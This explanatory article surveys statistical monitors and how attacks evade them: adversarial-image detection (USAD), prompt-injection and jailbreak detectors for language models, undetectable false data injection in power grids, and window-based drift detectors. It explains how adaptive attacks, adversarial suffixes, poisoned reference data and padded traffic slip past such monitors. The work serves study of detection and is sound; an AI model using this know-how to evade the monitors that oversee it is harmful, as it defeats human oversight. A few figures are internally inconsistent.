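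Statistical adversarial detection looks for such images by using a two-sample test to compare each incoming batch with a reference set of clean images. Operators set the threshold by random regrouping, as in the MMD test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that its version of the test labels a clean batch "adversarial" at most 5% of the time if operators choose that rate. In the proof, "clean" means only that the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set, so unaltered photographs from a new camera could still set off the test.

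An alarm points to an attack only if the statistic behind it reacts strongly to adversarial images and weakly to natural change. Earlier detectors mostly used MMD, a general test for distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues replace it with two statistics designed to detect the changes they expect an attack to cause in the classifier's features, the numbers it computes just before choosing an answer.

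### Spread and instability

Their first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), measures how widely the features spread. Adversarial images tend to lie slightly outside the region that normal images occupy, which can make a batch more or less spread out than usual. The spread, V, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images in a set, with similarity measured as in MMD. Then

VD = (V_ref − V_batch)²

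If the reference images have an average similarity of 0.5 and the batch has 0.4, VD is (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

The second statistic measures instability. Adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary between two answers, so a little random noise should disturb their features more than those of a normal photograph. To calculate the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), the operators follow three steps:

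1. They add random noise to each image 200 times and record the features of every noisy copy.
2. For each image, they compute a covariance matrix, which describes how much the features varied and in which directions.
3. They use MMD to compare the matrices from the batch with those from the reference set.

Zhou and colleagues used artificial data to check that the two statistics measure different things. When they spread the points out but kept them equally far from the boundary, only VD rose. When they moved the points from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02 without changing their spread, PCD rose from 0 to 1.64 and VD did not change.

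USAD combines the two into one score:

T = tᵀΣ⁻¹t, where t = (VD, PCD)

This has the same form as the Kalman filter's score for several sensors. The matrix Σ describes how VD and PCD vary together in clean batches. Suppose VD is three times its normal standard deviation and PCD is twice its own. T is 9 + 4 = 13 if the two are uncorrelated in clean data, but only 9.3 if their correlation is 0.5, because the second high value then adds less new evidence.

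The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255, the combined test detected every adversarial batch of ten images. VD alone also detected every batch, while PCD detected 49% and an MMD-based test 29%. When the attacks were fainter, with a limit of 1/255, the combined test detected just under 80% of batches, even with 50 images in each.

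### A natural shift against an attack

High detection rates don't help an operator find the cause of an alarm if natural shifts also set it off. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran VD and PCD on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD with a limit of 4/255. They used batches of 50 images and reference sets of 100. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial batch scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one.

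| Statistic | Natural batches flagged | Adversarial batches flagged | AUROC | Adversarial batches flagged when the threshold lets through 99% of natural ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD (instability) | 7.77% | 100% | 0.9996 | 99.57% |
| VD (spread) | 9.75% | 100% | 1.0000 | 99.93% |

They give no such comparison for the combined test.

The test separates the attack from the new photographs impressively well, but only by the size of the shift. It would flag about 5% of batches with no shift, so the new photographs raised that rate by only three to five percentage points. CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and a larger natural shift could score as high as the attack did. VD is especially prone to this problem because it is a single number that any change in variety can change. With the similarities from the earlier MMD example (0.6 among pupils' questions, 0.5 among older messages), a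 batch made up entirely of pupils' questions would have a VD of 0.01 even with no attack.

Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to tolerate an acceptable amount of natural shift. That is sensible if the operators already have samples of the natural shifts they expect, but it doesn't help when an unforeseen shift first appears.

### Diluted attacks, adapted attacks and other media

An attacker can also hide among ordinary users. When only 20% of a 50-image batch was adversarial, at a limit of 4/255, VD detected 78% of batches and the combined test only 35%. PCD had almost no signal at that level, so including it mostly added noise. When attacks were stronger, at 8/255, and 10% of images were adversarial, the combined test detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When 1% were adversarial, it flagged 7% of the 1,000-image batches, barely more than its false-alarm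 rate.

According to Zhou and colleagues, when the share of adversarial inputs halves, the test needs roughly four times as much data. The amount of data here is the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m new ones. With 100 reference images, raising the number of new images from 50 to 1,000 increases it only from 33 to 91, so operators who want to detect rare attacks also need a larger reference set.

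The researchers also attacked their own tests, using a version of PGD that fools the classifier while keeping the chosen statistic low. In batches of ten, VD's detection rate fell from 100% to 19% and PCD's from 49% to 39%. The combined test still detected 82% of these batches, probably because the attack had to suppress both traces at once. It also detected every batch of 30 or more. Against a different adaptive attack, which looked for the smallest change that would fool both classifier and detector, the combined test detected only 45% of batches of 50. An attacker who knows about the traces can therefore often remove them, though it is difficult.

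USAD also detected practically all batches in which the attacker had changed only a few pixels per image, and 81.5% of 65 attacked videos. Both statistics rely on the attacker modifying normal material, as these attacks do. Someone who collects unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong would also be manipulating it, but would leave no modification to detect. Such photographs might lie near a boundary and raise PCD, but so would difficult photographs from honest users.

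### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Text has no close equivalent of a slight change in a pixel's colour. There is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word, and a person who writes a jailbreak from scratch doesn't start from a clean original. Detectors for language models therefore mostly learn to recognise past attacks or flag whatever differs from past data. Both approaches often mistake natural change for an attack.

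Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its language model. Three detectors that they trained themselves had F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on ordinary test data and flagged 1% to 5% of harmless prompts. The same detectors flagged 31% to 46% of the harmless prompts about subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts that Shire and Kim selected from public collections.

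Changing only the format of harmless prompts made detectors flag them more often. Shire and Kim wrapped the prompts in JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), padded them with other text, or put a line resembling a system prompt in front. The three detectors flagged 78% to 81% of the results, and DeBERTa-PI, an off-the-shelf detector, flagged all of them. The original prompts came from a larger set of security-related prompts that was already difficult. The three detectors flagged 38% to 47% of that set, and the new formats roughly doubled the rate. A company could cause the same change overnight by connecting its chatbot to a new tool that sends requests as JSON.

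A stricter threshold would not solve this. One detector gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9, well above the borderline. Even with thresholds chosen to minimize false positives on the prompts from public collections while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above, the false-positive rate on those prompts averaged 23% to 28%, depending on the detector. Training on extra harmless examples written to resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but many remained on the public prompts. Part of the problem is that people who discuss attacks use the same words as people who carry them out. A fixed list of suspicious phrases caught under 4% of ordinary attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts.

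Detectors can also learn to recognise where a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Several datasets contained only one or the other, so a classifier could score well by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The attack classifier's AUROC was 0.996 when test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. On ordinary business emails from Enron, the false-positive rate was 0.8% if the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% if it didn't. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result, so Fomin doesn't claim that recognising datasets explains the whole gap.

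### Swahili and the Mahalanobis distance

A monitor can flag anything far from its training data instead of learning what attacks look like. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with MOOD, a benchmark of seven kinds of unsafe conversation that they had kept out of the training data. Some kinds, such as jailbreaks, involve an attacker, while in others the chatbot misbehaves by itself, for example by lying about a failed tool call.

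Researchers added the Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, a safety classifier for whole conversations. This distance measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from the average safe one, relative to the normal variation in each direction. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone detected 38.8% of the unsafe conversations on average. Adding the distance raised this to 44.8%.

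The researchers then machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, and the combination flagged 98.4%. The combination flagged 64.7% of jailbreaks, so it was more likely to flag a harmless conversation in Swahili than a jailbreak. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so a classifier that understood no Swahili and called everything safe would have matched the guard model's perfect score.

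When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, false positives fell to 7.6%, and detection of unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This fix takes little effort if operators can check the first few conversations of a new kind. But it also suggests that an attacker could influence the detector by slipping only a few messages into the reference data.

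### Moving a threshold to new users

Leong's tests on mixed traffic showed that a false-alarm rate measured on one set of harmless prompts may not hold for another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals and one that uses only the text. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users.

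One of the internal detectors, MTK, compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Chance alone could explain rates up to about 9%, because the researchers set the threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. Thresholds transferred more reliably between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

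Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but on the language model Llama-2, the average share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold so low that it also flagged many ordinary users. With a limit of 1% false positives, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their AUROCs reached 0.96. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

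Researchers can compare detectors fairly by setting them to produce the same number of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used this method to compare a language model's own refusals with monitors that check its internal activations for signs of a harmful request. The test used reworded prompts, including harmful requests made to look legitimate and harmless ones that sounded violent. Across 15 models, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and about 4.5% of the harmless ones.

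Latent Guard, a monitor that compares activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts, caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier based on word counts caught 24%. Latent Guard's 23% came from activations at the end of the user's message. Using activations from just before the reply raised this to 44%, but the scores there largely followed whether the model refused. An alarm based on those activations would therefore give an operator little evidence beyond the refusal itself.

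Monitors trained on more examples learned to tolerate harmless requests with alarming words. But when the threshold was set on those requests, one of these monitors still flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text. The models themselves refused only 4% of the wrapped requests.

### Construction or unfamiliarity

The adversarial suffix is the best candidate in text for a trace of how an attack was made, because programs that search for effective characters tend to produce strings that people wouldn't write. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, can reveal these strings. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a detector that measured perplexity over short stretches of text caught every prompt from SAA, a suffix attack, on three of four language models, with about 1% false positives. On the fourth, it caught 25%. Averaged over the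 other eleven families of attack, many of which use fluent language, it caught only 4% to 10%. Real users also sometimes write text with high perplexity. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, the detector flagged 12% to 17% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat.

The same kind of suffix can also hide requests from MTK, a different detector. On Llama-2, MTK caught 94% of a set of harmful requests without the suffix and 11% with it. The researchers then replaced a quarter of MTK's malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered both rates. The signs MTK uses to identify attacks therefore depend heavily on which attacks its operators have already collected.

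Operators can test what caused an alarm. If it stops after they add a few verified harmless examples of the same kind to the reference data, the monitor was reacting to unfamiliarity, as the Mahalanobis distance did with Swahili. If the alarm continues for material made by one method but stops when another method achieves the same effect, the trace comes from the method. High perplexity in an optimised suffix fits this description, as does the instability that PCD measures, though less certainly. VD is harder to classify, since both an attack and a new group of users can change the spread of a batch.

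Security vocabulary and unusual formatting are features of known attacks, but honest people use them too, and in Shire and Kim's tests they still caused false alarms after a good deal of extra training. An alarm based on them is a reason to read the messages. Signs that a prompt was generated automatically are stronger evidence of an attack, but their absence does little to rule one out, because an attacker may have written the prompt by hand.

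## The power-grid finding: false readings that leave the residual unchanged

Some manipulations do not change the statistic that a monitor tests. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows a power grid's layout and controls the right meters can falsify readings by any amount without changing the residual. Engineers had used residuals to find bad readings since about 1970. The attack also gets past the methods they had developed for cases where several meters are wrong together, because those methods detect bad readings with the same check.

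### State estimation

Grid operators need to know how much power each line carries and what would happen if a line or generator failed. They can't rely on meter readings alone, because every meter has small errors and some break. They therefore use state estimation, which calculates the grid's hidden condition from redundant meter readings.

That condition, called the state, consists mainly of voltage angles. The voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls as a wave, and the angle at a bus (a junction of lines, generators and customers) measures how far its wave is ahead of the wave at a reference bus. Power flows along a line from the end with the larger angle to the end with the smaller one. The full equations for these flows, called the AC model, are nonlinear, and solving them can be slow or fail. Engineers therefore sometimes use a linear approximation, the DC model, in which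 the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its ends.

For m meters and n unknown angles, the DC model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of angles and e the list of meter errors. The matrix H has m rows and n columns and describes how each angle affects each reading. It depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The estimate, x̂, is the state that best fits the readings. More exactly, it minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the model's values, with each square divided by the variance of that meter's errors so that accurate meters count for more. The solution to this weighted least-squares problem is

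x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds 1 divided by each meter's error variance.

To check for bad readings, operators calculate the residual, z − Hx̂, and raise an alarm if its Euclidean length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If all the meter errors follow the same bell curve, the squared length divided by their variance follows the chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so operators can choose τ to give the false-alarm rate they will accept. This test resembles the chi-squared test on a Kalman filter's innovations, but it doesn't use past readings.

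Suppose a grid has three buses, A, B and C, with an identical line between each pair. C is the reference, and the angles at A and B are x₁ and x₂. In suitable units, line A–C carries x₁, line B–C carries x₂ and line A–B carries x₁ − x₂. Each line has one meter, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.39. The table leaves out the random errors to keep the numbers simple.

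| What happens | Readings | Estimate of x₁, x₂ | Residual | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The meter on B–C breaks and shows 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 5.67, 4.33 | −0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.15 |
| An attacker falsifies the meters on B–C and A–B | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The angle at B really rises to 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In normal operation the readings agree, because 5 − 3 = 2. The broken meter sets off the alarm, but all three entries of the residual are the same size, so the operators can't tell which meter has failed. A fourth meter, for the total power leaving A, would let them isolate the fault. The false readings don't set off the alarm, and the last two rows are identical.

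### Why the false readings pass

The attack works in any grid that the DC model describes. Let c be the list of errors that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimated state. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual does not change. In the three-bus example, c is (0, 2) and Hc is (0, 2, −2), so the readings change from 5, 3, 2 to 5, 5, 0.

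The proof holds for c of any size, so the attacker can make the error as large as they like. Every entry of the residual stays the same, not only its length, so a method that looks for the meter with the largest entry gives the same result as it would without the false readings. False readings that don't have the form Hc always change the residual, though perhaps too little to cause an alarm.

The attack passes because it imitates a natural change of state. If the true state moved from x to x + c, the meters would show H(x + c) + e, which equals z + Hc, the readings the attacker sends. A stricter threshold or a better test of the same readings would therefore not help. Any test that flagged 5, 5, 0 as an attack would also raise a false alarm whenever the angle at B really rose to 5.

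Such a rise would be ordinary. With readings of 5, 3 and 2, the generators at A supply 7 units of power, those at B supply 1, and the customers at C use 8. With readings of 5, 5 and 0, A and B supply 5 units each and the customers use 10. An operator would conclude that demand had risen and that B had increased its output to meet it.

The imitation can be subtler in a larger grid. *Evaluating Power System Vulnerability to False Data Injection Attacks via Scalable Optimization* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks that operators would see as changes in demand at some buses, while total demand on the grid stayed the same. In the paper's simulations, the attacker also keeps each apparent change below a set percentage of the original demand to avoid suspicion.

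That limit matters only if operators know which states are probable. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) report that Kosut and colleagues proposed using such knowledge to detect the attacks. This could reveal an attacker who attempts too large a change. But it checks only whether the state is probable, not whether the meter readings are true, so a rare natural change would look just as suspicious as a false one of the same size.

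### How many meters an attacker needs

In the three-bus grid, an attacker must control at least two meters to produce a hidden error, because changing only one reading always breaks the agreement between the three. Any two meters are enough. For example, an attacker who controls the meters on A–C and B–C can add the same amount to both readings, and their difference will still match the unaltered reading on A–B.

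Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. An attacker who controls any k meters can always introduce a hidden error if k is greater than m − n. The attacker can't change the readings of the other m − k meters, which puts m − k conditions on the n entries of c. When k is greater than m − n, there are fewer conditions than entries, so some nonzero c satisfies them all. The three-bus grid has three meters and two unknown angles, so m − n is 1 and any two meters are enough.

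The operators can prevent this attack if they can trust any two of the three meters. Those two readings determine both angles, so the attacker can't move the estimate without contradicting a trusted reading. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set must determine the whole state by itself, so it needs at least as many meters as there are unknown angles. If the protected meters leave any part of the state undetermined, the attacker can falsify that part.

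Bobba and colleagues also consider checking some state variables independently, but this helps only with the variables checked. In the three-bus grid, measuring the angle at B independently would expose the false readings 5, 5, 0, but the attacker could still falsify the angle at A by altering the meters on A–C and A–B.

The guarantee for k > m − n applies even to an attacker who cannot choose which meters to falsify, and an attacker who can choose needs far fewer. Liu and colleagues calculated how many for five standard IEEE test systems, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses, assuming that meters record the power entering or leaving the grid at every bus and the flow on every line. In all five, falsifying four meters was enough to introduce some hidden error.

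Four is the expected number for a bus at the end of a single line, because its angle affects four readings: one at each end of the line, one of power at the bus itself, and one of power at its only neighbour. Buses that are not neighbours usually have no direct effect on each other's meters, so enlarging the grid doesn't raise this number.

The 300-bus system has 1,122 meters. The number an attacker needs there depends on the aim and on the choice of meters:

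| Meters the attacker can reach | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Some hidden error | 4 meters are enough |
| Any | A chosen error in one chosen variable, with the others unchanged | About 10 meters in most cases, always fewer than 40 |
| Any | Chosen errors in ten chosen variables, with the others unchanged | 55 to 140 meters |
| A random 30% | Some hidden error | Possible in about 60% of trials |
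| A random 700 | An error in a single variable, with the others unchanged | Possible for only 13 to 16 of the variables |

The guarantee would require 823 of these 1,122 meters. Four well-chosen meters can be enough to introduce a hidden error, while a few hundred random ones may not be, so the number of compromised meters is a poor measure of the danger. Defenders would have to secure about 300 meters to rule out every hidden error. They would also have to protect the readings on their way to the estimator, because an attacker could change the readings on the computers that store them.

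The proof already shows that the false readings pass the residual check, so the only new information from these simulations is how much access the attacker needs. They did not test whether operators would notice anything.

### Using the margin below the threshold

An attacker without the right meters for an exact imitation can still use the margin that the threshold leaves for ordinary meter errors. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. The false readings pass if

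‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖

The left side is the distance between the attacker's changes and an exact imitation, and the right side is the unused part of the threshold.

If the attacker controls only the meter on B–C in the three-bus grid, adding d to its reading gives a residual of length d/√3. With the threshold at 0.39, the attacker can add up to 0.68 without triggering an alarm, which raises the estimate of x₂ by two-thirds of that amount, or 0.45. If the attacker also controlled a second meter, there would be no limit to the error they could cause.

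The maximum error in the general case is (τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖)√λ, where λ depends on how strongly the compromised meters move the estimate compared with how strongly they move the residual. Liu and colleagues calculated this maximum for attackers with random sets of at most 10% of the meters, almost always too few for an exact imitation. On average, the maximum was more than ten times as large in the 300-bus system as in the 9-bus system. When attackers had 10% of the meters in the 300-bus system, the maximum error was 2 or less on the scale of the simulation for about 90% of the variables, but as high as 8.5 for a few.

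A lower threshold reduces these errors at the price of more false alarms. It does nothing against exact imitations, which don't use the margin.

### Knowledge of the grid

Liu and colleagues list several obstacles to a real attack. An attacker has to know H, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected equipment failures and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker also has to tamper with meters, which are often in guarded substations, or intercept their readings. Even then, experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. In the three-bus example, they could phone the power station at B and learn that it was supplying 1 unit, not 5.

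The 2009 paper warned that undetected false readings could lead to blackouts over large areas, but the 2011 article concluded that practical constraints strictly limit the attacks and that they pose no immediate threat to power grids.

Out-of-date knowledge of the grid can expose an attacker. Suppose the engineers add a second line between A and B, so that the meter there now reads 2(x₁ − x₂), and the angles are 5 and 3 as before. The true readings are 5, 3 and 4. An attacker who still uses the old H adds (0, 2, −2) and sends 5, 5 and 2, but a real change in the angles to 5 and 5 would have given 5, 5 and 0. The residual has a length of 0.67, above the threshold of 0.39. Operators can exploit this by deliberately altering the electrical properties of some lines, an approach called moving target defence.

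But an attacker may not need to get H from a control centre. Someone who recorded the three meters for a week would find that the third reading equalled the first minus the second, apart from small errors, and could then falsify the readings without breaking that rule. In a large grid, a program can look for all such rules at once. Engineers call these attacks blind because they rely on past readings instead of knowledge of the system.

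*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a survey, found that most work on these attacks assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the grid's layout and lines. It also described early results for attackers with partial knowledge or none. Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, developed an attack that learns the layout from measurements of power flows. The attacker then calculates their own residual to check the false readings before sending them. The researchers conclude that an attacker can soon acquire the full knowledge that earlier work assumed.

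That makes the secrecy of H a weak defence, but a blind attacker still has to read a lot of data and control the right meters. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) notes that estimating the full system requires voltages as well as line power flows. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) criticises research that assumes attackers have detailed knowledge of the grid or access to the detector. It also warns that research overstates what attackers can do if it ignores their limited access to meters, since the false readings have to remain consistent with the ones they can't change.

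### The nonlinear model

The proof depends on the DC model, and a false reading that fits this model may not fit a real grid. The DC model treats the flow on a line as proportional to the angle difference, but to a good approximation the flow is proportional to the sine of that difference. If an attacker wants the difference to appear to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 radians, the DC model gives an increase in flow of 0.3 units, but the true increase would be 0.28. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, reports that attackers who use the DC model are more likely to trigger the check for bad readings.

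They can avoid this if they also know the current estimate of the state. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the formula for the AC model, where h(s) stands for the readings that a state s would produce:

a = h(ŝ + c) − h(ŝ)

If the estimate moves from ŝ to ŝ + c, the residual is z + a − h(ŝ + c), which equals the old residual, z − h(ŝ). The best fit to the false readings can't leave a larger residual than this, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones will too.

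The attacker needs ŝ because the effect of a change in the state depends on the starting point. Raising the angle difference by 0.3 adds 0.28 units of flow if it starts at 0.2, but only 0.17 if it starts at 0.8. The nonlinear model therefore makes the attack harder to prepare but doesn't remove the weakness, because the false readings still match a state the grid could be in.

In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated the physical effects of false readings on a grid that used AC state estimation. Operators in the simulation trusted the false estimate and adjusted the generators to match it. Moderate false shifts in demand were enough to physically overload lines.

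Researchers disagree about how much this would endanger a well-run grid. Operators normally follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) argues that this safety margin makes physical damage hard to achieve. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They included the operators' usual safety calculations and still found attacks that would overload lines after a component failed. The two positions are partly compatible, because these overloads do no harm until a component fails.

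### Attacks on working grids

No attack that evaded the residual check on a working grid appears to be publicly documented, although some papers cite supposed examples. One is the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, which affected three regional companies and cut off 225,000 customers. According to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017), it was the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. The attackers opened circuit breakers by remote control, which cuts the power without any need to deceive a state estimator. *A Language for Modelling False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2021) attributes the blackout to false data injection, but it defines the term broadly, as altering data to change how a system behaves.

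Recent attacks have been similarly direct. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers' software and deleted files. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity. At the plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had also been attacked that December, and called the campaign the first with a purely destructive aim against the country's energy sector. Also in August 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Никаких взрывов, только смена IP-адресов* ("No explosions, only a change of IP addresses"),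 reported that attackers had stopped a British generator of about 15 megawatts by changing network addresses.

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than usual, because a successful attack would trigger no alarm to investigate. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), which uses generative models to produce examples for training detectors, describes real attacks as rare and concealed. But a simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers with extensive access can often do damage directly, and need false readings only if they want the operators to keep trusting the system. The intruders at the first Polish plant had spent a long time in its systems and had stolen sensitive operational information, so they had that kind of access and were able to gather knowledge.

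### Systems that change over time

The residual check looks at one moment at a time. A monitor that also knows how the system changes, such as one based on a Kalman filter, is harder to deceive, but Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that it has a limit of the same kind. They study systems that follow linear equations. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x and the attacker applies the signal u. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

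y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The left side is the system under attack and the right side is a system not under attack, so an attack is undetectable if normal operation from some starting state would produce the same readings throughout.

Suppose the excess pressure in a tank halves every minute, so that an accurate gauge shows 8, 4, 2 and 1. An attacker who adds 2 to every reading produces 10, 6, 4 and 3. Each of these is a possible pressure, so a monitor that checks one reading at a time accepts them all. A monitor that checks for the halving raises an alarm, because 6 is not half of 10. But if the attacker adds 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the gauge shows 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, as it would if the pressure had started at 10. If the monitor was already running when the attack began, it would detect one unexpected jump, as it would after a real disturbance.

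The attacker's error now has to fade at the same rate as a real one. Knowing how the system behaves over time therefore limits what the attacker can do, but it doesn't make the attack detectable. If disturbances in the system grow on their own, the hidden error can grow too.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also consider attacks on the physical system itself, such as opening a valve. If the meters report the result accurately, their readings agree with each other, so a monitor that checks each moment separately can never detect the attack. A monitor that follows the system over time often can, because the system's equations don't account for the change. An attacker who controls the right combination of valves and meters may still be able to hide it. The researchers designed an undetectable attack that steals water from a reservoir in a standard model of a water network.

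Operators might try to expose an attacker by sending a secret test signal through the system. This works against someone who replays old recordings, because the recordings don't contain the system's response to the signal. It fails against some other attackers, even if they don't know the signal, because in a linear system the response to the signal and the effect of the attack add up. If the operators secretly changed the pressure in the tank, the gauge would show the correct response plus the attacker's 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and subtracting the response would leave the same plausible readings as before.

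These results assume an attacker who knows the equations and the complete state of the system at all times, so they describe the worst case rather than a typical intruder. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if an undetectable attack exists in a system without noise, one also exists when the same system is noisy. Noise also lets the attacker send false signals that match the noise's usual statistics.

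## The same weakness in monitors of AI models

A test statistic reduces a large amount of data to one number, so many different sets of data give the same value. An attacker who knows which changes leave that number unchanged can make only those changes. In the power grid, false readings of the form Hc leave the test statistic unchanged. Suppose a chatbot's monitor tracks the share of messages that score above 0.5, which is normally 4%. Attackers can send 100 extra high-scoring messages without changing the share if they also send 2,400 harmless ones. The total number of messages would rise, but this monitor doesn't track the total.

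In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic warned that most drift detectors treat a change in the data as independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves the detectors open to manipulation. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) give the closest parallel to the grid theorem in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. They call changes that a particular detector cannot detect "drift adversarials", and work out exactly which changes these are for detectors that compare two windows of data.

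### Changes that window averages hide

Suppose a monitor compares the average of two hours of traffic with the average of the next two hours, then moves forward by an hour and repeats the comparison. Six hours of traffic allow three comparisons. Let v₁ to v₆ be the share of each hour's messages that comes from some new source. If every hour has the same number of messages, the monitor finds no difference when

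v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄

v₂ + v₃ = v₄ + v₅

v₃ + v₄ = v₅ + v₆

Shares of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 satisfy all three equations, although the source of the messages changes completely every hour.

Hinder and colleagues write each comparison as a row of a matrix W. The first row here is (½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0). The monitor misses the change if

Wv = 0

The vectors that solve this equation form the null space of W. The residual check in a power grid has the same form. In the three-bus grid, the check uses a single row, (1, −1, −1), which subtracts the second and third readings from the first. This row gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 for the attacker's addition of (0, 2, −2).

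To construct a hidden change, the researchers choose any two distributions, P and Q, and a non-constant solution v. They rescale v so its entries lie between 0 and 1, then draw data point i from P with probability vᵢ and from Q otherwise. P and Q can differ as much as the attacker likes, just as the error c in the grid could have any size. Comparing the two windows with KS, MMD or any more sensitive statistic would not help, because the average distribution is the same in both.

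Hinder and colleagues prove that monitors that update after every data point and have unlimited data miss only the following patterns. The current window has length l in each.

| Reference window | Changes the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Sliding: the stretch of length l just before the current window | Any pattern that repeats every l |
| Fixed: an initial stretch of data | Any pattern that repeats every l after the initial stretch and has the same average as that stretch |
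| Growing: all data before the current window | Any pattern within the initial stretch, followed by a constant mixture with the same average |

In a short stream, sliding and growing windows miss a few more patterns, such as swings that get steadily larger. Monitors that test the data in separate chunks have a more obvious weakness, because a change that starts and ends within one chunk can average out.

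The researchers tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points. The current window held 100 points, as did the initial reference window in monitors that use one. They ran an MMD test along each stream and recorded the smallest p-value, which should be close to 0 if the monitor detects the change. The table shows the 10th to 90th percentile range of these p-values over 500 runs.

| Pattern in the stream | Fixed reference | Growing reference | Sliding reference |
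|---|---|---|---|
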